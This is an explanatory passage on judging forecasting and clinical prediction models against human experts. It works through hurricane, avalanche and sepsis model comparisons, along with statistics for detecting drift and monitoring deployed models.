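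Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims that the model can give an extra day of warning. The centre's figures roughly support this when the model is compared with a good physics-based one. Its three-day error in the Atlantic was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the European weather centre's physics-based model's two-day error of 65.2. The official forecasts had an error of 62.2 nautical miles at 60 hours and 81.4 at 72, so they would have reached 66.5 at about 63 hours. The model's gain over the human forecasters was therefore about nine hours.

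None of these figures comes with a confidence interval, and the number of forecasts makes them look more certain than they are. The centre issues a forecast every six hours, so one storm can supply dozens, and a model that gets the winds steering that storm wrong may be wrong in all of them. If the 135 two-day differences between the official and model errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 30 nautical miles, the model's average advantage of 7.8 nautical miles would have a 95% interval of about 3 to 13. If, with the same standard deviation, they held only as much information as 25 independent forecasts, the interval would be about −4 to 20, which includes zero.

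A better way to calculate the interval is to treat each storm as one unit. The analyst draws storms at random from the season, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set, then recalculates the average difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of those averages. The Atlantic comparison omits the first two of the season's 13 storms because the model was not yet available, which leaves at most 11, few enough for one unusual storm to shift the average noticeably.

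Picking the best model in hindsight also biases the comparison. The Atlantic track comparison includes 12 models and combinations of models, and the one that ranks first has usually had some luck, so its lead is likely to shrink the following season.

Forecasters could also see the model's output while they wrote the official forecast, so the comparison is between the model alone and people who had the model, a dozen other aids and aircraft data. Seen this way, the Atlantic track results reflect rather badly on the forecasters, who would have done better by copying one of their own aids for forecasts 24 to 72 hours ahead. But they could not have known this in June, because it was the centre's first season with AI models in operations. Output from some of these models also did not always arrive in time to use.

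The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* says that the official forecast is the most skilful, "surpassing any individual model forecast". The National Hurricane Center's Atlantic track figures for 2023 to 2025 support this claim for the longer-established models, the best of which had about 5% less skill than the official forecasts. However, the 2025 track figures contradict the claim for DeepMind's model.

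### Rapid intensification

Splitting the results by severity matters most for rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum winds within 24 hours. It can turn a tropical storm into a major hurricane after people have decided not to leave. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, which accounted for about 10% of all forecasts.

The centre scores these forecasts with the critical success index, which divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. A forecaster who predicted 15 episodes, of which 10 happened, and missed 13 others would have an index of 10 / (10 + 5 + 13), or 0.36. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) found in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that the official forecasts had a higher index and caught a larger share of the episodes than any of the real-time models, including DeepMind's. DeepMind's model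 did about as well as HWFI, an older physics-based hurricane model. The comparison covers only storms that intensified rapidly, and scoring only extreme events can favour forecasts that tend to be high.

Part of the model's weakness here may come from averaging, because the centre's tables score the mean of 50 runs. If half the runs show a storm jumping from 60 to 100 knots on Monday and the other half show the same jump on Tuesday, the mean rises by only 20 knots a day and never meets the definition of rapid intensification, even though every run does. A forecaster who looks at the separate runs will see that a jump is coming, even though its timing is unclear.

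The official forecasts' advantage was less consistent over a longer period. In Atlantic cases from 2023 to 2025 where rapid intensification was occurring or forecast, the official forecasts had smaller errors than the models at nearly every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, they were among the best only up to 36 hours, after which some of the combined and regional models did better. Cangialosi and colleagues caution that the samples at the longest lead times are small.

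### Hurricane Melissa, 2025

On the morning of 25 October 2025, Melissa was a tropical storm south-east of Jamaica with winds of 60 knots. It reached Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale, in about 40 of the 50 DeepMind runs. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), the forecaster, Philippe Papin, wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was uncertain. He forecast a peak of 135 knots, just below Category 5.

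In the next advisory, the National Hurricane Center raised its forecast peak to 140 knots, which is Category 5. Rapid intensification seemed to have begun, and the latest run of a physics-based hurricane model also showed a Category 5 storm. The share of DeepMind runs showing Category 5 was still about four-fifths, as it had been that morning, so the forecast changed because of the new evidence from outside that model. The Center later noted that 48 of the 50 runs reached Category 5.

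Papin followed the model more readily when forecasting the storm's track. He gave weight to the AI models because they had forecast tracks best so far that season, and discounted the physics-based GFS because it had placed the storm too far east ever since it formed. The next day, in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 21* (2025), he blended DeepMind's mean with HCCA, a combination of models that corrects for their past biases.

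Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, tying the record for an Atlantic landfall. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* gives preliminary figures of 45 deaths in Jamaica and $8.8 billion in damage. The official track forecast from four days earlier was off by only 11 nautical miles. Over the whole storm, DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better, but the official wind-speed forecasts had smaller errors than those of every model up to 96 hours ahead.

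Papin's caution made very little difference, because his first figure was only five knots below his second and both were well below the actual wind speed. The forecasters also improved on the model's wind speeds while relying on it heavily, probably in part because they read its separate runs and forecast near the top of the range. We don't know how well they would have done without the model, because nobody recorded a forecast made without it. KSL credits the early Category 5 forecast largely to DeepMind's projections.

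### Hurricane Isaias and the 2026 season

For Isaias in October 2026, the forecasters committed themselves sooner, predicting a Category 2 hurricane in their first advisory, before the storm had a name and when many physics-based models still showed a weaker storm. Brennan, the centre's director, told KSL that the physics-based models had been inconsistent from run to run, while the AI guidance had been steadier and proved reliable.

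Isaias's winds reached 120 mph, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). It then weakened and came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm, causing an estimated $2 billion to $4 billion in damage (WLRN, *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026*, 2026). The first advisory correctly forecast the strength at landfall, though the storm had peaked one category higher.

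*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary comparison by the weather company HurriLab using the fair energy score, a proper scoring rule for sets of predicted positions that adjusts for the number of runs in each set. DeepMind's models came first, the European and US AI models next, and the physics-based systems last. The physics-based systems put the landfall too far west and at least a day late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. Three days ahead, DeepMind's models predicted the landfall time to within a few hours. However, Brennan said that the official blend of models beat DeepMind's on wind speed (KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*), the same split between track and strength as with Melissa.

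Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures for the 2026 season up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the track errors of DeepMind's model were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecast at five days. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed, and HCCA did best. Lowry reports that the model was still ahead on tracks in mid-October.

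These figures are preliminary, but they matter because they come from a second season. If the model's 2025 track results had been mostly luck, its lead should have largely vanished, and it hasn't. Most of the new evidence concerns the Pacific, though. The Atlantic had ten named storms but only one hurricane, so 2026 adds little evidence about how the model handles strong Atlantic storms.

Average error also doesn't measure steadiness, which forecasters provide on purpose. The centre accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, since a county can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had by far the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts jumped about while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin's impression was that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. Steadiness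 can also make forecasts lag. KSL reports that the centre's intensity forecasts often fell behind a growing storm because it used to raise them in small steps.

### What one storm can prove

Melissa and Isaias are good stories, and that is one reason to be careful with them. People retell the storms for which a bold forecast came true. In the Q&A, Hogsett said that the centre doesn't like to judge a new tool by one success or failure, and that in other cases the traditional models had done better. (He has since founded HurriLab, the company that made the Isaias comparison.)

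A single success should raise confidence in a model, but not to near certainty. Suppose an AI model gives an 80% chance that a storm will reach Category 5, and a physics-based model gives 30%. An emergency manager initially thinks the two models are equally likely to have the right probabilities for storms of this kind. The storm then reaches Category 5. That outcome was 2.7 times as likely (0.8 / 0.3) if the AI model's probabilities are right, so she should now be 73% confident in the AI model, up from 50%.

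Now suppose she sees five such storms, each with the same two forecasts, and four reach Category 5. Each of the four multiplies the odds by 2.7, and the fifth multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29. The odds become about 14 to 1, which puts her confidence at 94%. She should expect one miss in five from a source whose 80% forecasts are right 80% of the time, so one bad miss would have been weak grounds for dropping the model.

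This works only if the 80% and the 30% are independent evidence about each storm. Twenty successive forecasts for Melissa count as only one storm.

### Swiss avalanches

Avalanche forecasts are harder to score than hurricane forecasts. A hurricane's path is easy to observe, but even the record of avalanches is incomplete, let alone the record of slopes that did not slide. Techel and colleagues compared models with forecasters despite this, using 2,977 natural avalanches and 1,223 triggered by people, all from the three winters between 2022 and 2025. They looked up what each source had forecast for the place and day of each avalanche. They used only the model output that forecasters had at 3 pm the day before, so the models could not benefit from later corrections.

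In place of the missing non-events, they used a reference sample of 709 points spread across the Swiss Alps. For each level of forecast danger, they calculated an event ratio:

event ratio = number of avalanches at that level / number of reference cases at that level

Suppose there are 1,000 avalanches and 100,000 reference cases, each a combination of place, day and slope direction. The highest danger class contains 300 of the avalanches and 1,000 of the reference cases, so its event ratio is 0.3. The lowest contains 18 avalanches and 36,000 reference cases, so its ratio is 0.0005. The ratio rises 600-fold from the lowest class to the highest. If a source's ratings didn't separate dangerous slopes from safe ones, the ratio would be the same in every class.

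The event ratio depends on the number of reference points drawn (twice as many would halve it), so it isn't the probability of an avalanche. Dividing it by the ratio for the whole sample (0.01 here) removes this dependence and gives 30 for the highest class and 0.05 for the lowest. The 30 means that 30% of the avalanches fell in the 1% of cases that the source rated most dangerous. Like the AUROC, the method measures discrimination, not calibration.

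For natural avalanches, the ratio rose about 1,200-fold from the lowest class to the highest for the bulletin, 1,163-fold for the danger-level model and 286-fold for the instability model. One step up the scale typically multiplied the ratio by 2.2 for the bulletin, 2.07 for the natural-avalanche model, 2.0 for the danger-level model and 1.63 for the instability model. The instability model's low figure is not surprising, because its developers designed it for human-triggered avalanches. For those avalanches, one step typically multiplied the ratio by between 1.53 and 1.67 for the bulletin and by just under 1.5 for the two models in that comparison.

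Techel and colleagues call the human advantage small but statistically significant. The advantage is consistent, but its significance is doubtful. They resampled the data 100 times and tested whether the resampled results for the two sources differed. With enough resamples, this test will find almost any difference significant, and researchers can create as many as they like. Avalanches also cluster, with many on the same day after the same snowfall. If the researchers resampled avalanches one by one, as their description suggests, their intervals are probably too narrow, for the same reason as with forecasts from a single hurricane.

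The comparison also favoured the forecasters, who saw the models' output before they wrote the bulletin and had avalanche reports and field observations that the models lacked. The models still came impressively close, and Techel and colleagues suggest that the models could already be useful in remote regions with few observers.

The way the study applied the regional bulletin to single slopes favoured the models. The researchers subtracted one danger level outside the terrain the bulletin named, as SAFE does, and this crude rule discards some of what the forecasters knew. However, they also divided the models' output into classes with the same proportions as the bulletin's, which may have put the boundaries in unhelpful places. It is unclear how these effects balance out.

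Neither the hurricane nor the avalanche record shows how good the experts would be by themselves. To find out, a service would have to save three estimates for each case: the model's, the expert's before seeing the model's, and the expert's afterwards. Comparing the first two would show whether the model or the unaided expert is more accurate. Comparing the third with each of them would show whether the expert gains anything from the model or adds anything to it. Saving the expert's first estimate takes a minute or two, and nobody can make these comparisons later without it.

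### When there is no shared record

A hospital that installed a sepsis model last week has no record of its doctors and the model on the same patients, so it has to start from similar comparisons elsewhere, which psychologists have long made. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' judgement with a statistical rule, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. The rule did as well as the clinicians or better in all but one study.

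*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, is a much larger meta-analysis, covering 136 studies from medicine, mental health and other fields. Mechanical prediction, meaning prediction by a fixed rule or formula, was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. The result held for both experienced and inexperienced judges, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviews.

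These results are a good reason to favour a tested formula over the unaided judgement of someone looking at the same data. They are weaker evidence about someone with extra information, such as a nurse who sees that a patient has become confused. Meehl distinguished between collecting information and combining it, and his conclusion is about combining it. The studies tested formulas that researchers had built and checked, so a hospital can't assume that a system it has bought is equally good.

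A more serious difference is that the experts in most of those studies did not see the formula's answer, whereas today's hurricane forecasters see the models' forecasts and combine them. The closest modern equivalent of Meehl's comparison is therefore between forecasters and a mechanical combination of models such as HCCA. In 2025, the forecasters were more accurate than HCCA on Atlantic tracks at every lead time up to 96 hours. Their error at two days was 49.2 nautical miles, compared with HCCA's 52.5.

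That looks like an exception to Meehl's rule, but the forecasters may have had a model that HCCA lacked. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, said that DeepMind's model was added to some of the centre's combined forecasts only in 2026 (The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026)). The forecasters could already use it in 2025, so their lead over HCCA may have come from having the best model rather than from combining models better. HCCA's strong wind-speed results in 2026 fit that explanation, although they cover only part of a season.

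The hospital can therefore start by leaning towards a well-tested model wherever doctor and model have the same information, and keep its own record from the first day. Only the patients on whom they disagree help show which is more accurate, so the record must include enough disagreements. Suppose both give yes-or-no predictions, they disagree about one patient in five, and the model is right in 60% of those cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 200 disagreements, or 1,000 patients. A busy emergency department could collect that many cases in a few months. A hurricane centre that sees a dozen storms a year would need decades if it counted one yes-or-no prediction per storm, which is why it scores distances and wind speeds instead.

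## Checking that the model still works in this place and at this time

A hospital that relies on a model's record elsewhere assumes that the model will do as well this year, with its own patients and on its own computers. Results from one place often don't hold in another. DeepMind's hurricane model, for example, beat the official one-day track forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, but not in the eastern Pacific. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, because many of them run the same commercial models on large numbers of patients and learn the outcomes within days.

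### Why a good record may not carry over

A model may perform worse in a new place because the cases there are harder. Hundreds of US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which also makes their record-keeping software. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version at three hospitals in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 for all patients together, but 0.87 for those under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, probably because older patients more often have other illnesses that resemble sepsis. A hospital with mostly elderly patients should therefore expect an AUROC near 0.75.

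The event may also be more or less common than in the training data. Suppose a model learned from patients of whom 6% developed sepsis, and a hospital where only 3% do starts to use it. If septic patients look the same in both places, and so do the others, then

correct odds = model's odds × (local base-rate odds / training base-rate odds).

An estimate of 20% has odds of 0.25. The corrected odds are 0.25 × (0.031 / 0.064), or 0.12, which is a probability of 11%. Every uncorrected estimate is too high, although the AUROC does not change.

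Sometimes the data differ even though the patients are the same. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, describe how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto builds and runs its models. They point out that records often have several times for one vital sign, such as when a nurse measured it and when it entered the system. If developers use the measurement times, they give the model readings that it won't yet have in live use. A new form or a slower data feed can cause similar problems years after the model goes into use.

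The relation between the inputs and the outcome can change too. A new treatment may halve the death rate among patients with the same test results. A well-known case is Google Flu Trends, which from 2008 estimated flu levels from people's internet searches. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu Trends* (2014) that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and that official figures three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu levels. They suspected that Google's changes to its search engine had contributed to the errors. For example, suggesting related terms could lead healthy people to make flu-related searches. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

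### When staff prevent what the model predicts

A model can also look less accurate than it is because staff act on its alerts and prevent some of the deteriorations it predicted. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the 100 would deteriorate, and so would 20 of the other 900. Staff treat everyone flagged and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations. The records then contain 20 deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients, so only 20% of the alerts seem correct, when the true figure is 40%. The model also seems to have identified 20 of 40 cases, when it identified 40 of 60.

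In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated staff preventing the deteriorations a model predicts, by altering the outcomes in data from a published hospital model. The apparent AUROC fell as the simulated staff intervened more often and more effectively, although the predictions stayed the same. A hospital that mistook this fall for a loss of accuracy might recalibrate the model downwards. It would then get fewer alerts, and the deteriorations that staff had been preventing would return.

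The cleanest remedy is to withhold the alerts for a random group of patients, but that is hard to defend once doctors rely on them. Ansari and colleagues propose to estimate how many events the alerts prevented and add them back:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + (events prevented / patients flagged).

In the example this gives 0.20 + 20/100 = 0.40. It is hard to know that staff prevented 20 events, because that takes a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, which requires data on everything that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas sepsis models update their scores all day.

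An easier check is to track how many unflagged patients deteriorate. If the model influences staff only through its alerts, it doesn't change the treatment of the 900 unflagged patients, and 2.2% of them deteriorate with or without it. Successful treatment of the flagged patients therefore cannot explain a rise in that figure.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model produced alerts in 18% of the hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Alerts for a random 18% of patients would have missed 82% of the cases, so the model was only a little better than guessing.

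Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, reports how Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. (Antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, so a late score partly reflected what the doctor already suspected.)

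Singh did not say Epic's analysis was wrong, since the two groups had measured different things. But the Michigan figure is more useful to a doctor, who gains nothing from an alert that comes after she has already ordered antibiotics. The study cannot show how much of the gap came from the definition and how much from Michigan's patients, who may have been harder for the model to tell apart.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the alerts but missed more than 67% of the cases. It wouldn't have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

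Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven results for the first version, from three studies with a total of 922,754 patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. That interval is for the average, and a single hospital's result can fall outside it. The separate results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and their spread suggests that the next hospital to test the model could get anything from about 0.5 to 0.8.

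The two lowest results, 0.54 and 0.56, came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest came from hospitals where fewer than 5% did. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. A higher base rate doesn't lower the AUROC by itself, so the likely reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very ill patients.

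### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned it first. In the table, the sepsis rate leaves out patients who became septic before the model could score them. The last two rows show the score at which the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, and the share of patients flagged at that score who develop sepsis.

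| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site, so the improvement is real, but it is smaller than it would look if the new version were compared with the well-known 0.63.

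A hospital can't take its threshold from another hospital's paper, even for the same product, because scores differ greatly between hospitals. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its cases, and with Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would have had many more false alerts.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. The 60% leaves out sepsis cases that met the definition in that period. These were 30% of the cases at Michigan, so the chosen threshold caught about 42% of all cases there (0.6 × 0.7). Many of those early patients may have been so obviously ill that nobody needed an alert.

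Because the alerts were live during the study, they could have made the model look better than it was. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a doctor who orders both because of an alert helps to make the patient a confirmed case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates hadn't changed from earlier years, which is reassuring, though the four systems had already used alerts from the old version in those years. The AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the model was scored against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians.

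### Why most alerts are false

An AUROC of 0.9 sounds incompatible with alerts that are wrong three times out of four, but the AUROC takes no account of how rare sepsis is. In the Boston data, where the AUROC was 0.86, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalisations. The model caught 62% of those cases and gave no alert for 87.6% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, that means:

- 33 with sepsis, of whom about 20 have an alert (0.62 × 33)
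- 967 without sepsis, of whom about 120 have an alert (0.124 × 967)

Of the 140 alerts, 20 are correct, or about 14.5%. The false alerts come from a small fraction of a very large group. In general, if *s* is the share of cases caught, *f* is the share of other patients flagged and *r* is the base rate, then

share of correct alerts = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)).

If 30% of patients had sepsis, the same model's alerts would be correct 68% of the time, so a low share of correct alerts doesn't prove that a model is bad. In Boston, an alert still raised a patient's probability of sepsis from 3.3% to 14.5%, which may be well worth a nurse's visit.

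The burden on staff can be heavier than these figures suggest, because the model scores each patient repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues counted repeated predictions over the next eight hours instead of one result per patient, only 4% of positive predictions were correct and the AUROC fell to 0.62. The usual method of counting favours the model because it takes the highest score in the last hours before onset for patients with sepsis, which leaves out earlier false alarms, and because other patients often go home before they have had time to trigger a false alarm.

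Silencing repeat alerts, as Wong and colleagues recommend, can make the alerts much less accurate. In the Boston data, silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one reduced the AUROC to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alarms, which silenced the later alerts that would have mattered. A hospital should therefore test the alerts as staff will receive them, including any silencing.

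### Sudden and gradual drift

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts from Epic's first sepsis model three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, partly because they had cancelled elective surgery.

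University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* suggests that the patients in hospital were either sicker or too different from those the model had learned from. Cancelled operations alone can't explain the rise in alerts. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14% (953 / 6,634), but the number of alerts would have stayed the same. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients. The study did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows how many of those alerts were correct.

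The University of Michigan had paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. This was reasonable even without accuracy figures. The wards' routines for responding to an alert were built around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong response for a patient with COVID-19. (How to judge forecasts of something truly unprecedented is a separate problem.)

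Drift over several years is harder to see. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a model, trained on 2016 data, that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The researchers applied it unchanged to more than five million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked the outcomes the following March. Among the 10% with the highest scores, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. They estimate that this drop produced 18,288 more false positives in 2020, when the model flagged roughly 550,000 people.

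Most of this fall occurred because admissions and deaths became rarer, dropping from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, while the model always flagged a tenth of veterans. The model caught 48% of these events in both the first and last years, so the lower base rate alone would have reduced the share of correct flags to 14.4%. The AUROC was also stable, though calibration worsened among the patients with the highest estimates. Recalibration would not have made the flags more accurate, because it leaves the same people in the top tenth. To improve accuracy, the health service would have had to flag fewer people or find a model that ranked patients better.

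Kolla and colleagues associate the drift with the pandemic, but their yearly figures give reason to doubt this. They found little change between 2016 and 2018 and a fall of 1.4 percentage points between 2019 and 2020. Neither comparison includes the largest fall, from 18.4% to 15.7%, which came between the 2018 and 2019 scores. The outcomes for the 2019 scores date from December 2019 to March 2020, mostly before the pandemic disrupted US hospitals, so something else probably changed first. The model went into use in January 2019, and some of the fall could reflect better care for flagged veterans, but the data can't show whether it does. In the final year, some people may have avoided hospital when they needed it, and they would appear in the records as false positives.

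Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems for 18 to 24 months after they went into clinical use at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time. Each cell gives the figures from testing before deployment, the first six months of use, and the period after that, in that order.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
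|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.02 / −0.18 / −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.01 / −0.21 / −0.41 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 | −0.01 / −0.09 / −0.17 |
| D: adverse outcomes, from scans | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.00 / −0.08 / −0.19 |

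The slope and intercept are the *b* and *a* of the recalibration formula given earlier, so a model that needs no correction has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. If the study estimated the two together, system A's later figures mean that a score of 80% should have been 65%, and a score of 5% should have been 8%. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would have seen it fall by 0.01 in the first six months and concluded that the model still worked.

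System D is a partial exception, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months while its slope was still close to 1. Neither measure can safely replace the other.

Calibration got worse as more inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results, were missing or late. It had little connection with changes in patients' age and other demographics. These are associations in four systems at one organisation, and two things that both worsen over time will tend to look related. Still, the result is plausible, and if it holds, hospitals can fix the problem.

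### A monitoring routine

Monitoring starts before staff see the model's scores. In a silent trial, the model runs on live data, but only the people testing it see its output. The trial reveals problems with the data feed, and because staff don't see the alerts, they can't act on them to prevent the predicted events. The Boston figures come from such a trial.

The length of the trial depends on how common the event is and how long it takes to occur. A hospital needs about 90 sepsis cases to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that the model catches. At a base rate of 3.3%, that means about 2,800 patients. The three Boston hospitals saw that many in a week, but a hospital that admits 20 patients a day would need four and a half months. A trial of a model that predicts death within six months must last more than six months, however large the hospital is.

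The results serve as the hospital's baseline. Each month after launch, the hospital should recalculate the calibration intercept and slope, the AUROC and the share of alerts that are correct. It helps to hold the slope at 1 when calculating the intercept, because the intercept is then zero exactly when the number of events equals the sum of the predicted probabilities. A negative intercept then means the model predicts too many events overall.

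Monthly figures always vary, so the hospital needs to decide beforehand how much variation it will act on. A control chart plots each month's figure against a preset limit. Suppose the silent trial found 15% of alerts to be correct, and the hospital has 200 alerts a month. It should expect 30 correct alerts, with a standard deviation of about 5. A common limit is three standard deviations, so the hospital investigates if a month has fewer than 15 correct alerts.

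That limit catches a collapse quickly but a moderate decline slowly. If the share of correct alerts fell to 10%, each month would have only about a 9% chance of crossing the limit, and the decline could go unnoticed for most of a year. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better for catching moderate declines. Each month, the hospital takes 25, halfway between the 30 correct alerts it expects and the 20 it would worry about, subtracts the actual number and adds the result to a running total. The total never goes below zero, and a total above 15 triggers an investigation. If four months have 24, 19, 22 and 18 correct alerts, none of them would trigger the simpler chart, but the running total goes 1, 7, 10, 17 and triggers an investigation in the fourth month.

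Both charts are harder to interpret when staff prevent the events the model predicts. Ansari and colleagues note that one CUSUM method for calibration becomes less effective as clinicians' trust in the model grows. An alarm is therefore a reason to look for the cause, since the remedy depends on it.

| What the hospital finds | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Important inputs are missing, late or in the wrong units | Changed data recording | Repair the feed, and hide the scores until then |
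| Intercept has moved, slope and AUROC are steady | Different base rate | Correct the intercept with recent outcomes |
| Slope has moved, AUROC is steady | Different cases, or a changed relation between inputs and outcome | Refit both the intercept and the slope |
| AUROC has fallen among similar patients | Changed relation between inputs and outcome | Retrain or replace the model |
| Fewer alerts are correct, but flagged patients are doing better | Staff are preventing events | Estimate the events prevented before changing the model |
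| Staff can't keep up with the alerts, or a new disease has arrived | Different cases | Return the model to silent running and keep scoring it |

Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. Before launch, the hospital should also name the person who may switch the alerts off outside working hours. The hospital loses less by returning a model to silent running than by removing it, because it keeps collecting the evidence it needs to decide whether to bring the model back.

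### What to watch before the outcomes are known

In the systems that Kopanitsa studied, confirming sepsis took 3 to 14 days, and confirming an outpatient diagnosis took 2 to 8 weeks. Before then, a hospital can count missing and impossible values, measure how late the data arrive, and track the number of alerts and how often staff dismiss them. It can also compare the distribution of this month's scores with the distribution in the training data. The Toronto hospital recalculates shifts in its inputs and predictions every night, using the previous month's data.

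Checks on a model's inputs and scores, made before outcomes are known, can raise false alarms. In a bad flu season, both will change, but the model may still be accurate. The checks can also miss a real failure. If a new treatment halves the risk for patients with the same test results, the inputs and scores will look normal even though the model's risk estimates are twice what they should be. These checks can justify an investigation or a pause, but showing that the model is still accurate requires comparing its estimates with outcomes.

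### How anyone would notice that the experts had drifted

Doctors' judgement changes as well. A missed case can make a ward more cautious for months, and new colleagues bring habits from their last hospital. A model with fixed parameters at least gives the same answer to the same inputs. Few hospitals could check whether their doctors are as consistent, because few record doctors' estimates as probabilities.

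A hospital that does record doctors' estimates, before they see the model's figure, can use the same charts. The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Suppose a doctor gives 40 patients a year a 30% chance of deteriorating. If her estimates are right, about 12 will deteriorate, give or take three. If the true risk has fallen to 20%, about eight will, and the hospital can't reliably tell the two apart from a single year's figures. It would have to combine several doctors or several years, and by then the people may have changed.

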